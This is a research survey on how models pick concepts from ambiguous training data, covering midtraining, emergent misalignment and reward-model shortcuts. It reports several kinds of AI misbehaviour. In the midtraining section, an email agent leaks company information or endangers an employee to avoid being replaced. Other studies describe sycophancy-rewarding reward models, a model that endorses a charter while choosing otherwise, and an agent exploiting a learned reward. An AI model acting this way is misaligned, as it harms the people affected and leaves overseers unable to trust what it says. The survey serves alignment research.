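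The network has two or more output "heads", each of which must fit all the labels. It also receives unlabelled images in which the cues no longer coincide. Training pushes the heads' answers on those images toward statistical independence by penalizing mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could give the opposite answer to another head on every unlabelled image while using the same cue. If digits and vehicles are evenly and independently mixed in the unlabelled images, a digit head and a vehicle head share 0 bits. Two digit heads share 1 bit, and so do a digit head and its opposite. Once the heads differ, a person labels a few of the images on which they disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets those right.

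On images that join a digit and a vehicle, with the vehicle now the intended concept, earlier methods did no better than guessing on new combinations. DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, and a single label was enough to pick the better head. On bird pictures where the background had matched the type of bird perfectly in training, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, against 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. It did less well on a standard collection of celebrity faces, scoring 55% on the worst group, while a rival method tuned with group labels scored 81%.

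This applies Armstrong's suggestion about stacked digits, that unlabelled images can reveal which features vary independently, and it has the same limits. Two heads can represent only two of the many concepts that may fit the labels, and the method needs unlabelled examples in which the right cues separate. The person who answers the question must also be able to judge those examples. That is easy for a truck under a handwritten zero, but someone shown a doctored video of the diamond would confidently give the wrong answer.

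Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has applied a similar idea to agents with a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person picked which of two images showed the intended goal, and the agent trained further on the matching reward function.

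| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person picks the goal | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement because that agent beat the crude program by 16.2 points, while the ordinary agent beat the same program by 3.6. But the improved agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They report no comparison with an agent that received real rewards for randomly placed coins, so it's unclear how many misses came from the wrong goal and how many from lack of skill. The single choice between two images also works only if the intended goal is one of the two candidates.

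The company has made a stronger claim about faces. Its training images showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar, and it says that ACE separated expression from colour even though colour is a much easier cue. If so, the method can overcome a large difference in availability, which the networks trained on digits and vehicles did not. The company gave no accuracy figures when it announced this. No outside group appears to have replicated either result, which is difficult to do because the algorithm is secret. DivDis, which has public code, is therefore better evidence that the general approach can work.

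## Language models taught a narrow preference or behaviour

Most of the game-playing agents and image classifiers started with random weights, so they had to learn any concept they used from their training examples. By contrast, developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), after which it can distinguish cheap things from expensive ones and heroes from villains. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Those examples may still fit many concepts, but if the model already has the concepts, fine-tuning only has to select one.

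### Selecting a concept the model already has

Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that a model may learn some values easily because they are common in its pretraining text. Training would then only have to pick out a concept the model already represents in detail. Choosing one of 1,000 equally prominent concepts takes about 10 bits, whether the concept is simple, like "round", or complicated, like "what a Victorian bishop would approve of". The length of a concept's full description then matters less than it would in an untrained network, and the concept's prominence matters more.

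In a 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, AI safety researcher Owain Evans discussed an extreme example in which a model fine-tuned on Adolf Hitler's harmless personal details, such as his favourite soup or composer, came to identify as Hitler. Those details are not enough to teach a model who Hitler was, so it must have matched them to a person it had already learned about. Because each detail was harmless, even a careful safety audit would have passed the training data.

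In these experiments, researchers record what a fine-tuned language model writes, such as that it likes cream cheese, or which of several options it picks. Unlike the CoinRun agents, the model has no separately trained value function. In CoinRun, the policy and the value function learned different things, so a language model's stated judgement may also differ from whatever guides its choices.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

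A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic project, tested whether training a model on synthetic documents that discuss a spec changes what it learns from later examples. This added stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Chloe Li and colleagues' simplest test used chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, without giving reasons. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote two specs that explained the preferences, one by affordability and the other by support for America. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned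 both on the same cheese chats.

The two copies then extended their preferences differently. The one that had read about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the one that had read about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Chloe Li and colleagues measured how often each model expressed the value from its spec on topics outside the fine-tuning data, and averaged the results over four training runs.

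The midtraining documents state the value explicitly. The pro-America collection, released on the data page for *Model Spec Midtraining*, contains 6,400 documents, such as surveys, product reviews and podcast transcripts. They describe an assistant called Llama that judges cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. About a fifth concern its "core nationalistic philosophy", so the change in the model's politics is less surprising than it would be if the documents had discussed only cheese.

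However, when Chloe Li and colleagues midtrained control models on the same documents but fine-tuned them on general instructions instead of the cheese chats, the models extended the value less well. The cheese preferences contain no information about art or politics and don't show whether the value behind them is affordability or patriotism, yet training on them strengthened whichever value the documents had described.

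Here is how this could happen, using invented figures. Suppose that after reading about affordability, a learner gives a weight of 100 to "the assistant likes affordable things", 1 to "it likes American things" and 1,000 to "its tastes in cheese follow no pattern". The first two explanations each predict any one cheese preference with probability 0.95, and the third predicts it with probability 0.5.

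| Explanation of the preferences | Probability before any cheese examples | Probability after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Likes affordable things | 9.1% | 97.4% |
| Likes American things | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| No pattern | 90.8% | 1.6% |

Affordability stays 100 times more likely than patriotism throughout. The cheese examples only make it more likely that the preferences express some value, and the documents have already determined which one. The control would also fit a less interesting explanation, in which midtraining taught the model some facts about the assistant and the cheese chats taught it to talk like that assistant.

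Chloe Li and colleagues also tested the method in a more serious situation, where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking company information or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none involving such a situation. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

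The advantage of midtraining depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Midtraining helped at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, but on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning also came close to zero harmful actions at the upper end of that range. This is roughly what we would expect if the documents act as a starting preference, which matters most when there are few labels.

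Giving reasons for the rules also helped. The researchers compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons behind them and one added many detailed subrules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. A rule fits many possible purposes, and stating the intended one seems to have ruled out some of the others.

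### Why other midtraining experiments found less

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a larger experiment with mostly negative results. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing fictional AIs that behave well when tempted to misbehave, and another on a matching set in which the AIs misbehave. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

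On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the three models scored in the expected order. The differences mostly disappeared on tests less similar to the documents. In ordinary chat, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about misbehaving AIs behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model that had read about neither. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

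OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made AI alignment more salient to the models, however the stories ended. This hypothesis fits the chat results better than the idea that the models copied the characters in the stories.

A Google DeepMind team had more success with Gemini 3 Flash, then one of the company's main models. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how the team adapted Chloe Li and colleagues' method, training the model first on documents in which Gemini shows certain good traits (midtraining) and then on chats that demonstrate them (fine-tuning). The team used four safety tests unlike the training data, including one where the model plays a therapist to a client with delusions. Fine-tuning helped on all four. Midtraining helped on most, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning, but the team spent many weeks without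 getting good results from it, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities.

| Experiment | What the documents described | What the model trained on next | Effect beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese test (Chloe Li and colleagues) | The assistant's own values and the reasons for them | Cheese preferences that fit either value | Clear, in the direction of the documents |
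| OpenAI | Fictional AIs behaving well or badly | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little or none |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing good traits | Chats that demonstrate the traits | Improvement on most safety tests |

These results conflict less than they may seem to. The cheese test measures which of two explanations a model adopts for preferences it is learning, while OpenAI tested whether stories about other AIs improve a model's behaviour by themselves. Nothing in the later training of OpenAI's model concerned good behaviour, so the model never saw an ambiguous example that its documents could have helped it interpret. The experiments also differ in model size and type of later training, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. The Gemini team's experiment isn't a replication of the cheese test either, because its chats openly demonstrated the traits it taught.

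Comparisons between documents and chats can also be uneven because one model trains on more text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents about compassion with questions and answers on similar matters. The model midtrained on documents trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the model that learned from questions and answers trained on about 0.19 million, because only the answers counted. Any advantage for documents could come partly from this 27-fold difference.

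The Gemini team wanted their model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but every question was unclear, so the examples also fit the rule "always ask for clarification". The model learned this broader rule and asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Mixing in ordinary chats, which contain many clear questions with direct answers, helped with problems of this kind.

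### What a few contrary examples do

The cheese test shows what midtraining can do when the later examples are perfectly ambiguous. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they aren't. In its invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which shares out work by rules about skill and how recently each crew was hired, but not price, or it can choose the cheapest crews. The researchers set the prices so that the two motives led to the same choice in some problems and different choices in others.

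One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, was midtrained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on the same amount about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. On new problems where it did not, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This fairly strongly confirms the cheese result in a larger model and an unfamiliar setting.

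Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The copy midtrained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and the copy midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The contrary examples help explain the reversal because they made the labels unambiguous. With them in the data, "choose the cheapest" fit all 8,192 examples, while the charter fit 98%. By the earlier calculation, which assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, each contrary example provides about 4.2 bits of evidence, so 164 of them would outweigh a starting preference of nearly 700 bits. The profit-trained copy may have resisted reversal better because "choose the cheapest" is a much shorter rule than the charter, or because models already lean toward profit after pretraining.

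If the contrary examples are corrections, it is useful that a few of them can override a mistaken idea the model learned from earlier documents. But developers rely on midtraining mostly because the later examples are flawed, and real training data probably contains many small, unintended biases. Wentworth's hope for alignment by default required data too noisy to teach a system its raters' habits, but here a consistent 2% of examples was enough to override midtraining.

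Most worryingly, Baines and colleagues found that conversation didn't reveal the change. The charter-trained copy that had seen the contrary examples mostly chose the cheapest crews, but it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the copy that hadn't seen them. Its stated judgement therefore tracked a different concept from its choices. The Gemini team found a milder version of this gap in their early midtrained models, which could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

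Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. Baines and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem, using another model, Gemma-4-26B. Midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points with fine-tuning and 8 with reinforcement learning, when the model did not reason before answering. In a version where it did reason, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

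Midtraining was also a poor substitute for demonstrations. In one experiment, the researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning. Models without charter midtraining learned those five just as well as models with it. On the other two clauses, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the smaller Gemma-3-27B. These gains shrank when the midtraining documents described the two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples.

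Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and their trading world is much simpler than the situations that worry AI developers. They also expect that companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study. Still, their results are the best evidence so far on how easily later labels can undo a preference learned from text.

### Bad advice that spreads

Midtraining is a deliberate attempt to choose the concept a model learns. In emergent misalignment, a model generalizes from its training in a way nobody intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

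The insecure code examples fit both "write insecure code" and "do harm", and the model at least partly learned the broader concept. People tend to settle on the narrower meaning after hearing just three Dalmatians called "fep", and thousands of examples that all involve code would seem to favour a narrow concept even more strongly. Emergent misalignment is often less complete than its name suggests, though. In one test, 4.48% of the answers from an open model fine-tuned on bad medical advice were both coherent and misaligned.

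One explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes language models as picking up "personas" from their training text, some helpful and some careless or misleading. Miles Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these personas with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other and could predict whether a model would misbehave. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that the persona features cause the behaviour.

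Miles Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This fits the idea of selection quite well, because so few examples probably would not have rebuilt the model's concept of a helpful assistant if fine-tuning had destroyed it.

### Distance from the training examples

Mingxuan Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the persona explanation is misleading. They represent each question by the original model's internal activity when it reads the question, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. They then measure how far that vector lies from the average vector of the fine-tuning prompts:

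distance = 1 − (*a* · *c*) / (|*a*| |*c*|)

where *a* is the vector for the new question and *c* is the average for the training prompts. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Mingxuan Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on various kinds of harmful data, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer. The average correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. They calculated the distances using the original model, so the result is a prediction of where the misbehaviour would appear.

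The figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network, although they found the same pattern across many layers. For three of the four kinds of training data, open-ended questions, which leave more room for bad answers, also tended to lie closer to the training prompts.

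They also found that the format of the data mattered a lot. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the code versions produced about half as much misbehaviour on average. If the model were simply learning "be malicious", it's hard to see why the same wrong advice about blood donation would have less effect when a function returns it.

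If the persona explanation is right, we should also expect different kinds of harmful data to cause the same internal change. Mingxuan Li and colleagues calculated a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model, the average difference between its internal activity during bad answers and during good ones. The directions were similar for medical and financial advice but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model's activity raised the rate to 15.28%.

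This is good evidence against a single switch for evil that works in every case, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Mingxuan Li and colleagues point out that models instructed to act evil did so with no consistent relation to distance from the training data, whereas fine-tuned models misbehaved mostly near it. But an instruction is present in every conversation, so it affects all of them. A persona acquired through fine-tuning might need something in the question to bring it out, just as a person may be rude only at work.

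Distance from the training data doesn't explain everything either. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but it changed how bad the answers were by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale, and distance didn't predict these changes. A direction fitted to the models' earlier answers predicted them moderately well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but it is harder to interpret than distance.

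### Whether efficiency is an explanation

Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer a different reason for the spread. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning reaches a general solution (misbehaving broadly) much more easily than a narrow one (misbehaving only on the training topic). Soligo and colleagues supported this with measures of efficiency and stability.

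Researchers need a narrow solution for the comparison, and one way to get it is to penalize the model for changing its answers to unrelated questions. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the original model's probability for each possible answer and *q* is the new model's. If the original model gives a harmless answer 99% of the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, D is about 0.10 bits. Soligo and colleagues experimented with a penalty of this kind. In effect the penalty adds labels that mean "answer everything else as before", and these are diverging cases that rule out the general concept. A model that stays narrow under the penalty therefore shows that a narrow solution exists, but not that the model would find it from the harmful examples alone.

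Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without adding labels, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which set the size of each training step. They then looked for runs that fit the financial advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. The largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only 2 to 5 points with 200 or more, so the larger gaps were probably noise. However, the runs all started from the same model and may never have come near a narrow solution.

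Efficiency may be a matter of simplicity, but we can't tell which concept is shorter without knowing how the model represents them, just as nobody could say whether "dangerous" or "spider-shaped" was shorter without choosing a language. If the model already has a concept of malice, "be malicious" needs only a pointer to it, while "be malicious about money" needs the pointer and a condition, or in Boolean terms two features instead of one. This would also explain why pretraining matters, since a network without a concept of malice would have no such shortcut. But "give reckless financial advice" may itself be a single familiar concept for a model trained on a lot of text about bad brokers.

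Measuring a solution's efficiency from training risks circular reasoning. A natural measure is how well a model fits its examples for a given amount of change to its weights. But training changes the weights in small steps and usually stops once the examples fit well, so it tends to reach solutions that need little change. Saying that the model learned the broad concept because it was more efficient is then close to saying that the model learned what training reaches easily. The claim still has some content, because the narrow solution could have needed just as little change. It would explain more if researchers could measure efficiency before fine-tuning and use it to predict which datasets will cause behaviour to spread beyond the training examples, including the roughly twofold difference in spread between medical advice and the same advice written as code.

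Measurements of the original model predict some of the spread. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards, which broadly agrees with the results on distance. The scores of the pretrained model, before any training as an assistant, also correlated with the scores after harmful fine-tuning, but the correlation averaged only about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

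They also fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more general misbehaviour, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Neither the persona explanation nor the efficiency explanation gives an obvious reason to expect this, because good chemistry answers don't point to a malicious character and "be malicious" doesn't fit them. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning partly overwrites earlier safety training. If so, some emergent misalignment involves no choice between concepts, and researchers would need to subtract the effect of harmless fine-tuning before attributing the rest to the harmful labels.

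## Reward models learned from human preferences

Besides fine-tuning language models on written examples, developers train them with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and can then score answers that nobody has compared.

### Fitting scores to pairs of answers

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. They then fit it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

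P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% if they are equal and 90% if A's reward is higher by 2.2. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Suppose that in every training pair one answer is a point better in quality and 100 words longer, and that people pick it 90% of the time. If the reward model can use only these two features, r = (weight on quality × quality) + (weight on length × length in hundreds of words), and the better answer's reward is higher by the sum of the two weights. Any weights that add up to 2.2 fit the data perfectly, but they give different predictions for a pair in which the better answer is 100 words shorter.

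| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Chance of preferring the better answer in training | Chance when the better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

If both weights start at zero, ordinary training raises them equally and ends in the middle row. If the network receives the length signal at twice the strength, training gives length more weight, and the last figure falls to about 21%. Signal strength had the same effect on image classifiers.

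### Phrases, length and flattery

According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the features that reward models exploit include wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that, on mathematical problems, existing reward models' scores varied a lot with answer length and tended to be lower for longer answers. Length can therefore count for or against an answer, and a developer who expects only a bias toward long answers could miss the opposite bias.

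In the second test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Someone who always chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would pick the preferred answer 80% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the original data was only 70.6% accurate, so the phrase alone was a better predictor of the preferred answer than that model.

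They then put the phrase in front of 30% of all test answers, whether or not those answers were preferred. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered training data was 59.2% accurate. We would expect about 62% from a model that always chose the answer with the phrase when only one had it, and judged normally otherwise. The reward model seems to have chosen the answer with the phrase in nearly every such case.

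These figures come from answers written beforehand. In use, a reward model scores answers from a language model that is training to raise its score, so training produces more answers that exploit any mistaken preference. Yang and colleagues' results on mathematics show that reward models with similar ranking accuracy can have very different effects in training. An existing type of reward model ranked 66.1% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for the standard type. When they trained a language model against the existing type, the share of problems the language model solved fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. Training against the standard type left the share at 67.8%.

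### Why more of the same data doesn't help

In the example with quality and length, a million more pairs of the same kind would leave all three rows of the table equally good. Real data are less extreme, because the better answer is sometimes shorter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved that the problem can persist even then. They analysed direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that fits much the same formula but trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

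For one quality feature and one length feature, and provided that training makes only small changes, their solution simplifies to

weight on length ∝ (m_L − ρ × m_Q) / (1 − ρ²)

Here m_L and m_Q are the preferred answer's average lead in length and in quality, each scaled so that its mean square is 1, and ρ is the average product of the two leads. If m_L = 0.4, m_Q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the weight on length is proportional to 0.1/0.64, or about 0.16, and the weight on quality, from the matching formula, to about 0.41. More pairs from the same source would give more precise estimates of m_L, m_Q and ρ but wouldn't change their true values.

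In this formula, the weight on length is zero if m_L equals ρ × m_Q, which means that the winners are longer only to the extent that length goes with quality. This would happen if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the model could measure everything they cared about. This exception is consistent with the theorem, under which the weight is only "generically" not zero. In practice a model measures quality imperfectly, so length usually provides extra information, such as how much effort went into an answer.

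Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network. When they reversed the correlation between the irrelevant features and quality, the network picked the better option about 25% of the time. According to their summary, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, accuracy stayed near 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

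Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways, and to choose the winner of each pair at random. A model that is 90% confident the longer answer will win is badly wrong on about half of these pairs. Its average loss, which training tries to reduce, is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both answers the same score. Training therefore lowers the weight on length but not the weight on quality, because the two answers are equally good.

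Ties add a positive number to 1 − ρ² in the formula. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and their gaps in length are typically twice as large as those in the ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.16 to 0.05 and the weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.41 to 0.47.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating affected which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but they correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. With ordinary training, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data and 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding pairs of equally good hotels that differed greatly in the irrelevant features raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on similar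 data unchanged. When the tied hotels differed only slightly in those features, accuracy on the reversed data rose only to 77%.

Unlike examples designed to correct a particular bias, ties can reduce the weight on features that nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them. But someone has to judge that the two answers are equally good. A commenter on the researchers' summary objected that a hurried human judge can only see which answer looks good. The reply was that ties can't improve on the best judgement available, but ties judged carefully can still remove features that mislead a hasty judge. If two answers seem equally true to everyone but one is false, calling them a tie would teach the model that the difference doesn't matter. This resembles the problem of the reporter that outputs what people would believe.

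Some ties also help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ordinary pairs, then picked the ties it scored most unequally, since those are the ones it gets most wrong. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on reversed hotel data reached 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

On a second task, in which safe answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test, the same method reached 68.4%, compared with 59.3%. The researchers made those ties by deleting the emojis from safe answers, which required knowing which feature was misleading. Neither study tested ties on ordinary preference data, which has unknown correlated features.

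### Adding reasons, or separating the causes

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the choices fit "pick the large box" and "pick the red box" equally well.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space. The method splits the reward for each clip of the robot into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the model so that the first part alone accounts for the person's choice. The stricter version requires the remainders for the two clips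 to be equal.

The researchers trained on simulated cubes and then swapped the colours. On the picking task, the model with ordinary training chose the right clip 54% of the time, even though the task description mentioned "the larger cube", so naming the feature was not enough by itself. The model trained with reasons chose correctly 82% of the time. A simpler method that used the reasons as an extra training signal reached 62%.

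Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods without this split. The method with the split kept improving and reached 91%. It reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

A program generated these reasons, and they were always correct. People may be wrong about why they prefer something, or may name only one of the features they care about. For example, a reader who likes a long answer because it flatters them will probably say they liked it because it was thorough.

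Yang and colleagues' own method, which needs neither ties nor reasons, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part. A second predictor is used to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information makes those predictions accurate. On the data with the planted phrase, this model was 70.6% accurate, compared with 59.2% for the ordinary reward model.

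It isn't obvious why this works, because nothing in the labels marks the phrase as irrelevant. Removing everything predictive from the second part should, if anything, push the phrase into the first. The method also penalizes the first part for keeping too much information, but a single phrase takes little to store. Perhaps the penalty helps in some less direct way, in which case the benefit may not extend to other correlates.

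| Method | What changed in the test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties (Moya and colleagues) | Irrelevant hotel details point the wrong way | 64.2% | 86.7% |
| Stated reasons (Hwang and colleagues) | Cube colours swapped, picking task | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Separate factors (Yang and colleagues) | New collections of mathematics problems | 83.0% | 85.6% |
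| Separate factors (Yang and colleagues) | New collections of dialogue | 59.7% | 62.3% |

The first two tests reversed a correlation that the researchers had built, which left a lot of room for improvement. The last two used existing collections, where nobody controlled which correlations changed, and the gains were under three points. These smaller gains may be closer to what a developer would see on real data.

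### What the starting model contributes

A reward model begins as a language model, so it already has biases before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these biases in ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word or part of a word in its vocabulary.

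When scoring answers to a question asking for the best thing ever, one Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The original Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference before preference training.

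We would expect this if the comparisons contain little information about how to rank love and freedom. Few people who rate chatbot answers have to choose between the two, so both rankings fit the labels and the reward model keeps the starting model's leaning. The researchers also trained their own reward models on different sources and amounts of preference data, and report that the leaning was "surprisingly durable".

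The difference between the two families is moderate, though. In the Llama-based models' top ten answers, an average of 3.67 were about relationships and 2.33 about achievement, so even these models didn't favour achievement overall. One-word answers are also far from ordinary use, so a model's ranking of "Love" and "Freedom" may not predict how it would score two long answers about a family dispute. Still, the study shows that developers who use identical preference data can get different evaluators if they start from different models.

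### Good in itself, or good for what follows

A preference also may not show whether a person likes a situation for itself or for what it leads to. Someone choosing a car may be thinking of how well it will age. If a learner treats the choice as a sign of immediate reward, it confuses reward with value, the expected total of future rewards. In his Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses a three-state example to show that even slightly confusing the two can be disastrous, a result he credits to Marklund and colleagues (2026).

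The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and then a terminal goal with a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on. The instrumental state is worth visiting only because it leads to the goal, just as a scorpion in the bedroom is bad only because it might sting.

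Suppose M = 100 and the wait averages 98 steps. A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state, along with a learned reward that is 95% true reward and 5% value.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
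| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99 | 99.95 |

The learned reward still ranks the goal far above the other states. But an agent that follows it would earn 3.9 per step by staying in the instrumental state and only 1.04 by going round the cycle, so it stays and does as badly as possible. In this example, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to cause the failure. With a larger M and a longer wait, an even smaller share would be enough.

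The example is deliberately extreme, and Van Roy doesn't estimate how often real tasks resemble it, but he describes a 2017 experiment in which something similar happened. People compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. They presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained an agent on it, and the agent stopped at the top of the ladder.

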